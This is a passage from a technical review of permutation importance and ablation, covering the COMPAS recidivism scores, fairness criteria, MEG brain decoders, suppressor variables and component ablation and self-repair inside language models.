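They also retrained the model without each group of features. The loss was 0.94 times the original without race and sex, a slight improvement, and 1.87 times the original without the other three features. An analyst who saw only the reference model and the refit might have concluded that race and sex hardly matter. But the range shows that shuffling race and sex can raise the loss by up to 56% in a model that predicts the COMPAS score almost as well as the reference model.

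To draw conclusions about COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues assume that their model class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, whether COMPAS uses them directly or through proxies missing from the data. Under this assumption, they conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest role in COMPAS, and matter less than the admissible features. The second conclusion is less secure than the first because the bootstrap intervals for the two estimated ranges overlap between 1.62 and 1.73, although the ranges themselves don't.

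Nobody can check the assumption without access to COMPAS. In a simulation, Fisher and colleagues used linear models to estimate the reliance of an increasingly curved function. Their intervals, two to four times as wide as those from a standard bootstrap, contained the true value often enough under moderate curvature but not under strong curvature. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The cap on the weights is another limitation, because it keeps the reliance on the admissible features at or below 3.61 for every model in the class, good or bad, and COMPAS could exceed that figure.

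### Decisions can depend on race when the model doesn't use it

COMPAS is known not to use race as an explicit input, so a race column would not affect its output and would score zero. Other inputs may still act as *proxies*, features that carry information about race. Fisher and colleagues note that prior misdemeanour convictions may be one, because arrest rates for such offences differ between groups for reasons other than behaviour. Their analysis shuffled race and sex but left the number of priors intact, so the range of 1.00 to 1.56 leaves out any influence that race has on the score through a defendant's record.

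This influence can be large, as an invented example shows. Two groups are the same size, and 40% of each will reoffend, but police arrest members of group A more often for the same behaviour. A tool flags everyone with a long record and doesn't receive group membership as an input.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among those who will reoffend | 80% | 60% |
| Flagged among those who will not | 40% | 10% |
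| Flagged overall | 56% | 30% |

Group membership has an importance of exactly zero in this tool, whichever loss function is used, yet members of group A are almost twice as likely to be flagged.

Whether that zero is informative about fairness depends on the definition used. The table lists fairness criteria that Raskutti and colleagues match to different kinds of irrelevance, and its last column applies them to the example.

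| Criterion | What it requires | Does the tool meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Predictions are independent of the attribute | No |
| Equalized odds | Predictions are independent of the attribute once the true outcome is known | No |
| Equality of opportunity | The same, but only among people with a positive outcome (here, reoffending) | No |
| Proxy fairness | No other feature carries information about the attribute that the remaining features lack | No |
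| Individual fairness | The prediction doesn't change when only the attribute changes | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Setting the attribute to another value doesn't change the distribution of predictions | No, if group membership leads to longer records |

The tool meets only the criterion about direct use of the attribute. Even that result depends on a narrow reading of individual fairness, which informally usually means that similar people receive similar predictions. Here, two people who behaved identically could receive different predictions because police arrested only one of them.

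Fisher and colleagues also discuss conditional statistical parity, which requires decisions to be independent of the attribute among people who are alike on a list of legitimate features. The tool satisfies this criterion if the list includes the length of a person's record. They warn that the criterion becomes superficial when the list is too long, and that the list should not include proxies for the attribute.

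A zero doesn't even rule out direct discrimination. Suppose a model adds ten points to the risk score of everyone in one group, and group membership is unrelated to reoffending and to the other features. Under squared loss, group membership has zero permutation importance, for the same reason that X does in the earlier model that predicts 3X for an unrelated target. Fisher and colleagues avoided this problem by making the COMPAS score itself the target.

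A positive score doesn't prove unfairness either. In the example, 57% of flagged people in group A will reoffend, compared with 80% in group B. A model that estimates probabilities could use group membership to correct for the inflated records in group A. Group membership would then have positive importance under log loss, even though the model would be correctly treating a long record in group A as weaker evidence.

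### Low scores by design

Low scores can come from ordinary training or from leaving a feature out, but developers can also produce them deliberately. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone can modify a trained model so that many popular importance methods give misleading results. The modification can hide the model's discriminatory use of a sensitive feature. It changes accuracy only slightly, so a check of predictive performance would be unlikely to reveal it.

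A developer can also get a reassuring score without tampering. If the model class reliance range for a sensitive feature starts at 1, the developer can train many good models and submit one with a low score. That model may use proxies for the feature and treat the groups just as differently. In either case, an auditor who relies on importance scores sees only what the developer chose to present. The auditor can test for unequal treatment without those scores by comparing the model's decisions and error rates between groups, but this requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

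### Why one ranking cannot fit every good model

An organisation may want a single ranking of features that stays valid whenever it retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is impossible under certain conditions. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model gives the first a higher importance.
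- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives the first a higher importance and another gives the second a higher importance. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, and if it is also stable, it keeps that order for both models. The ranking is therefore not faithful to the model that gives the other feature a higher importance.

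The assumption follows from symmetry between two features. If exchanging them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping the two inputs in any model that relies on one more than the other gives a new model with the same expected loss and the opposite order of importance. A class that contains both models therefore satisfies the assumption.

If one good model uses a feature and another doesn't, no single label of "used" or "unused" can be correct for both. Model class reliance avoids this contradiction by giving the range of reliance on the feature across good models.

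The result holds only when collinear features are also similar in importance, although the paper's subtitle states it for collinear features in general. In loan data from Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and their order of importance never became unstable.

To find out how often rankings change in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They computed importance with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for some pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5, at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer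 than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

These figures depend on the training settings. When Caraker and colleagues tried three configurations of the trees on eight of the datasets, four to six of the eight were unstable each time. The datasets come mostly from a benchmark collection, so the 68% may not hold for the tables that companies or hospitals use. A single unstable pair is also enough to classify a dataset as unstable, even if it has hundreds of features, which partly explains the high share among large datasets.

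The survey doesn't measure permutation importance, but a separate test on the breast cancer data does. Of the 435 pairs among the 30 features, 41% changed order in more than 10% of comparisons under SHAP, compared with 91% under permutation importance. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher variance of permutation scores. Many of the changes are probably noise, since redundancy can push most of the scores on these data close to zero, where small errors can change the order. The models also had different test sets, and when another run with SHAP kept the test set the same, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102.

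Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They train many models, average each feature's importance and report ties between features they still can't distinguish. This can require more models than their suggested minimum of 25. For two measures of nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98, the order differed between single models 45% of the time and between averages over 25 models 30% of the time.

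Instability across models could affect rejected loan applicants, because US lenders have to tell them the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the top reason depended on which model supplied the explanation. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a stable top reason, with tied income features in 12% of cases. But the averaged reason describes the 25 models collectively, and the one model a lender uses may have rejected the applicant for a different reason.

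## Brain decoders: what a silent sensor says about the brain

In neuroscience, a *decoder* is a model that predicts from a brain recording what a person was seeing, hearing or doing. It can have thousands of features, whereas the models of COMPAS had five. Researchers often use a decoder's importance scores to draw conclusions about the brain as well as the model.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses several hundred sensors around the head to record the weak magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce. The brain region nearest a sensor may have information about what the person saw even if scrambling that sensor's readings doesn't make the decoder worse, and a high importance score for the sensor doesn't prove that the region has such information.

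Csaky, van Es and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable many-class decoding for MEG*, used permutation importance to find when, where and at which frequencies MEG recordings differ between pictures. Csaky's doctoral thesis (2023), *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, adds tests and a warning about how to interpret them.

### One decoder for 118 pictures

In two of the three datasets, 15 people looked at pictures, 118 in one dataset and 92 in the other, with each picture shown 30 times. In the third, 22 people looked at 8 pictures. Each trial (one showing of a picture) in the first two datasets lasted half a second and produced 15,300 numbers, one for each of 306 channels (three at each of 102 positions) at each of 50 time points. Csaky and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each person and held out a fifth of the trials for testing. With 118 pictures,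 that meant 2,832 training trials and 708 test trials per person, and guessing would be right 0.85% of the time.

In the first stage of the main decoder, a neural network learns to compress the 306 channels into 80 weighted sums that help tell the pictures apart. In the second, a standard linear classifier predicts the picture from those 80 sums at all 50 time points. The network has no non-linear steps, so the whole decoder is linear. Learning the compression for this task, instead of using a standard method that does not use the picture labels, raised accuracy by 24.2 percentage points with 118 pictures and 20.2 with 92.

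In *Group-level brain decoding with deep learning*, Csaky and colleagues also trained a non-linear network on all 15 people at once. It identified 38% of the 118 pictures correctly, compared with 45% for linear networks trained on each person separately. Further training on each person's own data raised the group network's accuracy to 50%. Accuracy for the decoders trained on one person ranged from 5% to 88% across people.

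### Shuffling by time, place and frequency

Csaky and colleagues make a map by scrambling one part of every test trial at a time and recording how much the decoder's accuracy falls.

| Map | What they shuffle within each trial |
|---|---|
| Time | The values in a 100-millisecond window, across channels |
| Place | The values at one position, across time points, with its three channels treated together |
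| Time and place | The values in a 100-millisecond window at four neighbouring positions, across both |
| Frequency | The strength and phase of one frequency band, across channels |

The usual procedure instead gives each example a value from another example. Shuffling a sensor's readings over time preserves their average. If a picture changed only the sensor's average level, much of that information would remain after the shuffle, and the sensor could score close to zero even though the decoder relied on it. The scrambled trials also contain magnetic fields that no brain would produce, so the scores partly depend on how the decoder extrapolates.

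The time map for the 118 pictures peaked about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The non-linear decoder, which covered a full second, had a similar peak and a smaller one around 650 milliseconds. The second peak could be a response to the picture disappearing at 500 milliseconds. In both decoders, the most important sensors were at the back of the head, over the visual areas. Importance decreased with distance from these areas, and the same sensors stayed the most important throughout the trial.

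The frequency map is harder to interpret. Importance was highest at about 4 Hz and fell at higher frequencies, but so did the strength of the recorded signal. Csaky and colleagues attribute the peak to filtering and coarse frequency resolution. Scores above 25 Hz had to be close to zero because the researchers had filtered out those frequencies before training. Csaky later trained decoders on data that included higher frequencies and saw no improvement in accuracy. This is better evidence than the map that those frequencies add little, although a decoder trained on more data might have found useful information in them.

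A high score doesn't show what kind of brain activity produced it either. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) applies permutation importance to a neural network that decodes imagined speech. Importance peaked at 242 milliseconds, but some appeared between 100 and 170 milliseconds, which the paper attributes to visual processing and reading. In that earlier window, the network may have been using the person's response to the on-screen prompt instead of their inner speech.

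### Separate decoders for each window or sensor

Before this, researchers usually trained a separate decoder on each short time window and plotted accuracy over time. Csaky and colleagues did the same with 90 overlapping windows, and also trained a decoder for each sensor position. The resulting curves and maps looked much like those from shuffling. For the 118 pictures, the single decoder was 10.5 percentage points more accurate than the best window decoder, and training all the window decoders took about ten times as long as training the single one.

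Csaky also tried an "inverse" version of permutation importance that shuffles everything outside a window or sensor position. The methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffle one part | How much does this decoder rely on the part when everything else is intact? |
| Shuffle everything else | How well does this decoder do when only the part is intact? |
| Train a separate decoder on the part | How well can a decoder of this kind do with the part alone? |
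| Train a new decoder without the part | How much does the part add to everything else? |

The third method is a single-feature refit that treats a whole window or position as the feature, so it measures marginal information. A window can score high on this method even when its permutation score is low because other windows repeat its signal.

The recordings probably contain such repetition. With the 118 pictures, a decoder trained on the best 200-millisecond window was as accurate as one trained on all 500 milliseconds. Adding the other 300 milliseconds therefore did not measurably improve accuracy, even though decoders trained on some shorter windows within them predicted the picture well above chance.

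### Why an informative sensor can score close to zero

Csaky warns that part of the recording may contain information about the picture even if it doesn't influence the decoder. The paper and the thesis nevertheless describe the maps as showing where the information is. This is often reasonable for high scores, but low scores are much less informative, for reasons specific to these recordings.

Neighbouring sensors pick up the same sources. A current in the visual cortex produces a magnetic field that spreads over many sensor positions, so permuting the data from one position leaves much of the signal intact at the others. Permuting the three channels at each position together removes only the overlap within that position.

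Cleaning the data increases the overlap further. According to Csaky, the noise-reduction software left only about 64 independent signals in the 306 channels, so any one channel can generally be calculated exactly from the others. Even the best decoder would lose nothing if a single sensor were missing, so a strictly conditional score would be zero for practically every sensor, including those over the visual cortex. Plain shuffling can still give these sensors positive scores, but the scores depend on how the decoder happens to divide its weight among them.

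The decoder also had little data to learn from. Even after compression it had 4,000 inputs per trial, more than the 2,832 training trials, and the network that learned the compression was right on almost 100% of its training trials. In some cases, a decoder trained on 300 milliseconds beat the one trained on all 500 by a few percentage points. The extra inputs could only have added information, so the full decoder must have failed to use its inputs well. A weak signal at a sensor far from the visual cortex could be real and still have no effect on such a decoder. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) lists similar obstacles to interpreting the weights of linear decoders: highly correlated inputs, weak signals and many dimensions.

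Finally, a poor decoder can't produce large importance scores. For the person whose decoder identified the picture only 5% of the time, permuting a sensor could lower accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. That person's map would look almost flat beside the map of someone with 88% accuracy, even if their brains responded in the same places. The published maps are averages over people, so they mostly reflect those whose decoders work well. Csaky notes that averaging can also blur the maps.

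### Suppressors: high scores without a signal

Conversely, a high-scoring sensor may not record any response to the picture. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose that one channel records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, while a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The best decoder therefore gives the two channels equally large weights, although the second contains none of the signal of interest. Statisticians call the second channel a *suppressor variable* because it helps the model cancel noise.

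Permutation importance has the same problem. Suppose the signal is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the heartbeat has a variance of 4. The decoder makes no errors on the original data. Shuffling the second channel makes the decoder subtract the wrong heartbeat, which raises the squared loss to 8. Shuffling the first channel raises it to 10, so the second channel's importance is 80% of the first's, even though the second contains no signal.

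Redundancy can then reverse the ranking. Suppose ten channels record the same mixture of signal and heartbeat, an eleventh records only the heartbeat, and the decoder subtracts the eleventh from the average of the ten. Shuffling one of the ten raises the loss by 0.1, while shuffling the heartbeat channel still raises it by 8, so the only channel without the signal scores 80 times as high as any other.

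Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the importance scores for a more general model. (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) The target y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

x₁ = y + noise₁  
x₂ = noise₂

The two noises follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The second feature is independent of the target, but it reveals part of the noise in the first. The best classifier adds the two features with weights α and −α·c·s₁/s₂ and predicts 1 if the sum is positive. Wilming and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1, which gives

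α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

They then use the weighted sum itself as the prediction and calculate the rise in squared loss when each feature is shuffled:

importance of x₁ = 2α + 2α²c²s₁²  
importance of x₂ = 2α²c²s₁²

Shuffling either feature stops the noise from cancelling, and the term shared by both formulas is the resulting increase in error. The formula for x₁ also includes 2α because only x₁ is related to the target. The suppressor scores zero only if the noises are uncorrelated.

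With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, values that Wilming and colleagues use in their illustrations, α is 0.70. The table also shows the results as accuracy, which doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled.

| | x₁ | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance, squared loss | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Fall in accuracy when shuffled | 46.9 points | 16.0 points |
| Accuracy of a classifier using it alone | 86.8% | 50% |

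The classifier is right 96.9% of the time with both features and 86.8% of the time without x₂, so x₂ helps. It has conditional information about the target but no marginal information, like one bit of an exclusive-or. Wilming and colleagues count any score above zero for x₂ as an error, because they define an important feature as one that has a statistical association with the target. But the score correctly reflects the classifier's reliance on x₂, and is misleading only if it is read as showing where the signal is.

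For the same reason, conditional permutation and leave-one-out refits would also give x₂ a positive score. A decoder trained on x₂ alone reveals the problem, because its accuracy stays at chance. The two kinds of map in the work of Csaky and colleagues agree, which is reassuring because separate decoders for the sensors at the back of the head would have failed if those sensors had only cancelled noise.

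A time period can also act as a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a decoder that subtracts activity before a stimulus from activity after it, to remove slow background changes. The decoder gives the period before the stimulus a large weight. Someone who took that weight as evidence of a signal would wrongly conclude that the brain responded to the stimulus before it appeared.

### Converting a linear decoder's weights into a map

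Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for linear decoders. They map the covariance between each channel's readings and the decoder's output, instead of the channel's weight. In the heartbeat example, the output is the pure signal, and the second channel is unrelated to it, so that channel's covariance is zero. The same calculation gives zero for x₂ in the model of Wilming and colleagues.

In 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where the channels containing the signal were known, the decoders' weights had a correlation of only 0.44 to 0.76 with the true map, depending on how the decoders were trained. The corrected maps had a correlation of at least 0.96. The decoders gave large weights to a group of channels with no signal so consistently that these weights would have passed a significance test, so repeating an experiment doesn't expose a suppressor.

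The correction works only for linear decoders, although Haufe and colleagues say that non-linear ones are just as hard to interpret. Partly for this reason, Csaky and colleagues use permutation importance, which they could apply unchanged to their non-linear network. Csaky acknowledges that permutation importance doesn't solve the problem that Haufe and colleagues raised.

### What a negative result would need

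Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses a decoder's weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon might remove tissue that mattered and spare tissue whose signal only helped the decoder cancel noise. Researchers would need several further results before they could treat a low permutation score as evidence that a brain region carries no information.

Before concluding from a sensor's zero importance that a brain region lacks some information, an analyst would have to show that the recordings could contain it. Each sensor picks up a mixture of sources from different regions, so the analyst has to estimate which currents in the brain produced the readings. Deep sources produce only weak fields outside the head, and filtering may have removed the relevant frequencies.

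The decoder would also have to work well for the people in question, and shuffling all the sensors that pick up the region's activity together should have no effect. Even then, other regions might supply the same information. The most direct test is to train a new decoder that can learn non-linear relationships on the region's estimated activity alone, and see whether it does better than chance. Log loss would be a better measure than accuracy because it is more sensitive to weak signals.

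The number of trials limits how weak a signal this test can detect. With 118 pictures and 708 test trials, guessing gets 6 right on average. If the trials are independent, a decoder has to get at least 11 right to beat chance at the 5% level. It has an 80% chance of doing so if its true accuracy is about 1.9%, more than twice the chance level. Combining the test trials of all 15 people would lower the required accuracy to about 1.1%. A region with a weaker signal is more likely to look uninformative.

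Researchers can check the whole procedure by simulating a weak current in the region that varies from picture to picture, and adding its field to the recordings from every sensor it would reach. Even if the decoder detects this planted signal and finds nothing in the original recordings, the conclusion applies only to the pictures in the experiment, since a region that responds identically to all 118 might respond differently to others.

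## Components inside language models: unused is not the same as absent

Researchers can read and overwrite every value inside a language model, whereas MEG sensors record brain activity from outside the head. This access makes experiments much easier, but a zero is still hard to interpret.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between positions, and *neurons* transform the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a running total that later layers take as input. A component's *activation* is the value it produces for a particular text.

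### Permutation importance inside a network

*Resample ablation* replaces a component's activation on one text with its activation on another text chosen at random, then runs the rest of the network as usual. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define it as drawing the activation from an independent copy of the input. This is the formula for permutation importance, with an internal activation in place of an input column. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a version that permutes activations within a batch of texts (25, for example) by moving each one to the next text, then records the change in loss. As with shuffled columns, the network may have to extrapolate, because other components keep their values from the original text.

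Li and Janson compare the output after ablation with the model's own original output, not with the correct answer, so their score also detects components that change the predictions without making them better or worse on average.

Researchers also use *zero ablation*, which sets the activation to zero, and *mean ablation*, which sets it to its average over many texts. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), resample and mean ablation delete only information that varies between texts. Zero ablation also deletes information that is constant across texts, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

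The choice of replacement value can change the result, as Yavuz (2026) found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect under zero ablation. Setting their activations to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%. Replacing the activations with their average, or with their values from other questions, changed that preference by at most 1%. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from the mean of 0.12.

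These neurons resemble the columns of nines in the six-row table, which scored exactly zero. But the neurons' small variations could still encode which country a question was about. Resample ablation shows only that the answer barely depended on those variations.

In other models, the choice between zero and mean matters less. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured the drop in grammatical accuracy under both. The two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

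Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do damage. *Deletion* removes information about the text, and *spoofing* inserts false information. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, their method did only 17.7% as much damage as resample ablation, so spoofing caused more than four fifths of the resampling damage. In the earlier example with Y = X², wrong values caused only half of the rise in loss.

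A high resampling score can therefore greatly overstate how much the model's performance depends on the information. A true zero doesn't overstate this, because Li and Janson prove that substituting their constant never reduces performance more than resampling does.

### Encoded, used and needed

A claim that a component "represents" something can mean at least three things, and each requires its own test.

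| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activation encodes a property | Train a probe to read the property from it |
| The model uses the property there | Change the encoded value and check that the output changes to match |
| The model's behaviour depends on the component | Remove the component and compare the outputs |

A null ablation result is direct evidence against the last claim, but only for the texts and the replacement that the researchers tried. It is weaker evidence against use, and no evidence about encoding.

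Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws a similar distinction in philosophical terms. On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a traveller is guided only by its information about the city's streets.

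A model can also use a component whose removal does not change the output. Suppose one component contributes x to the output, and a later component contributes nothing unless the first is removed, in which case it supplies x instead. The output is x either way. The first component's *direct effect*, which is the change in output when it is removed and every other component stays fixed, is x. Ordinary ablation measures its *total effect*, which includes the reactions of later components and is zero here.

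### Self-repair

This toy model comes from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), who found similar behaviour in a real network and named it *The Hydra Effect*. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete plays, to a model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded the *logit*, or raw score, of the token the intact model ranked first. When they did this at middle layers, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the resulting drop in the logit. Later attention heads contributed more to the logit, and late neurons that normally lower it lowered it less.

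*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of this *self-repair* in GPT-2 small to two heads that normally make the model's leading answer less likely. These two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair when the researchers ablated three heads that copy names.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single heads and ordinary text. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the loss. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalization, a step that rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Some self-repair therefore needs no backup component.

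Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that the repair is incomplete. A few components matter far more than the rest, so these should still stand out after partial repair. On a narrow task, however, the repair can be complete.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone. The correct completion is "Mary". Three heads copy the right name to the output. Removing all three changes the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

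Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. An analyst therefore has to know which components to remove to find the backups.

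A search for backup components can also find almost nothing. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers removed the components they had identified as processing animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, and searched again. They found almost no replacements in any of the four models. They caution that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more components.

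Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups lie dormant. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons in steps and measured how much 81 later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution approximately followed a straight line:

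contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, ranging from 1 (its normal value) to −1 (its value on the opposite statement). "Own" is what the component contributes independently of the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to it. γ was negative in 52 of the 68 components. These components oppose the signal in the intact model and oppose it less when it weakens, so no component has to switch on.

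Under this formula, a component can also score zero while the model uses it. At λ = 1 the contribution is own + γ, so a component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing overall. Resampling can also miss an effect, because λ stays close to 1 and little changes if the replacement comes from another true statement.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea mainly on one task, at one position in the text. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also followed a line, all with a negative γ. The effect of removing one component understates what it contributed, whether its backups are dormant or already active.

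### Six neurons that share a job

Neurons can also be redundant without any reaction from later layers. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without the group, the model's top continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial".

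To see what each of the six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues set nearly all the other neurons in those layers to zero and tried every subset of the six. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions stay the same.

| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest alone | 0.68 |
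| None | 4.56 |

All six neurons look irrelevant when tested one at a time, including the one that can produce most of the group's effect by itself. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A group that copies names and other text from earlier in a passage doesn't work this way. Removing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Scores that change with the sample

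Single-component scores can also be too small to measure reliably. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) examined scores that might be used to shrink a model by deleting its least important parts. The study covers four models that solve school mathematics problems step by step. Two are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, and two are ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Mishra scored attention heads by the rise in log loss on a chosen set of tokens after mean ablation. Each run used 128 correct solutions to compute the scores and separate problems to test the reduced model.

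The neuron results come from one model family, and the figures are for the smaller DeepSeek model, which has 250,880 neurons. Mishra scored groups of neurons on two separate halves of the data and compared the rankings. A rank agreement of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Neurons per group | Rank agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
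| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest effect that Mishra could distinguish from rounding error. A near-zero score for one neuron is therefore almost guaranteed, so we can learn little about the neuron from it.

Adding up the effects of removing single neurons did not reliably predict the effect of removing them together. For all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum was negative, which suggested that removing the group would improve the predictions. But removing the whole group made them worse in 45 of the 50 cases.

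Mishra concludes that individual effects cancel out. The evidence for this is weaker than that for poor reliability, because the neuron scores were gradient-based estimates. These estimates failed the study's own check, with a rank agreement of only 0.65 with true ablation. All 50 sums had the same sign, so the estimates may be biased in one direction.

The choice of loss also produced misleading near-zero scores for heads. When Mishra scored only the tokens of the final answer, the loss was tiny in all four models, because the written reasoning had already stated the answer. In the smaller DeepSeek model, one of the 336 heads received 97% of the total importance. When Mishra removed the 40 heads with the lowest answer-based scores, accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower than when he removed 40 heads chosen by their effect on the reasoning tokens, so many of the heads that seemed unimportant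 were needed to reach the answer.

### What a successful probe proves

A probe avoids the problem of self-repair because it reads the activations without disturbing the network. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict from the activations at one step of a written solution whether the model could reach the right answer without that step. The probe is a small non-linear network with 128 hidden units that receives the activations from every layer, averaged over the tokens in the step. In five reasoning models, it was right at least 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

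A high accuracy like this could have less interesting explanations, and Nikankin and colleagues ran several controls:

- They trained the same kind of probe on simpler descriptions of each step, such as its word counts. These probes did worse, so surface wording doesn't account for the full result.
- They gave the language model each step without the preceding text. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points, which shows that the activations combine the step with its context.
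- They trained a probe on a model with random weights, to check whether the result depended on what the model had learned in training.
- They repeated the test with other labels, because the original labels came partly from the model's own gradients and the test might have been circular.

Another possible control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Accuracy on held-out data should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, information has leaked between the training and test examples.

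None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. A network can carry a property forward in the running total without any later component using it. The property may also be deducible from other information that the model does use.

To test whether a model uses an activation, researchers have to change it and predict how the output should change. Yavuz did this with two-step questions, which require a model to identify an intermediate answer first. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a question whose answer was the intermediate name, here Simba. Three small models then began their answer with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 two-step questions. When 12 random neurons were used instead, the preferred answer never changed to the intermediate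 name.

This is better evidence of use than a drop in accuracy because the output changed in the predicted direction. But values from unrelated questions also greatly weakened the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption. In 17 of the 28 cases in which the full group of 12 neurons reversed the preference, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could reverse it alone.

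### Shuffling a probe's inputs one at a time

A probe is itself a model, so an analyst can compute permutation importance for its inputs. The scores describe the probe and not the language model, because the analyst shuffles those inputs after the language model has run.

When a property is spread over many activations, a zero for one of them reveals little even about the probe's information. Suppose a property has variance 1, and each of 1,000 activations equals the property plus its own independent noise with variance 9. If the property and the noise are normally distributed, the best probe weights all the activations equally, even if it could learn a non-linear rule. Under squared loss, the formula of Gregorutti and colleagues for correlated features then gives the results below.

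| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle one activation | Loss rises by 0.00002 |
| Shuffle 500 together | Loss rises by 0.50 |
| Shuffle all 1,000 together | Loss rises by 1.98 |
| Retrain the probe on one activation | Explains 10% of the variance |
| Retrain on 500 | Explains 98.2% |
| Retrain on all 1,000 | Explains 99.1% |

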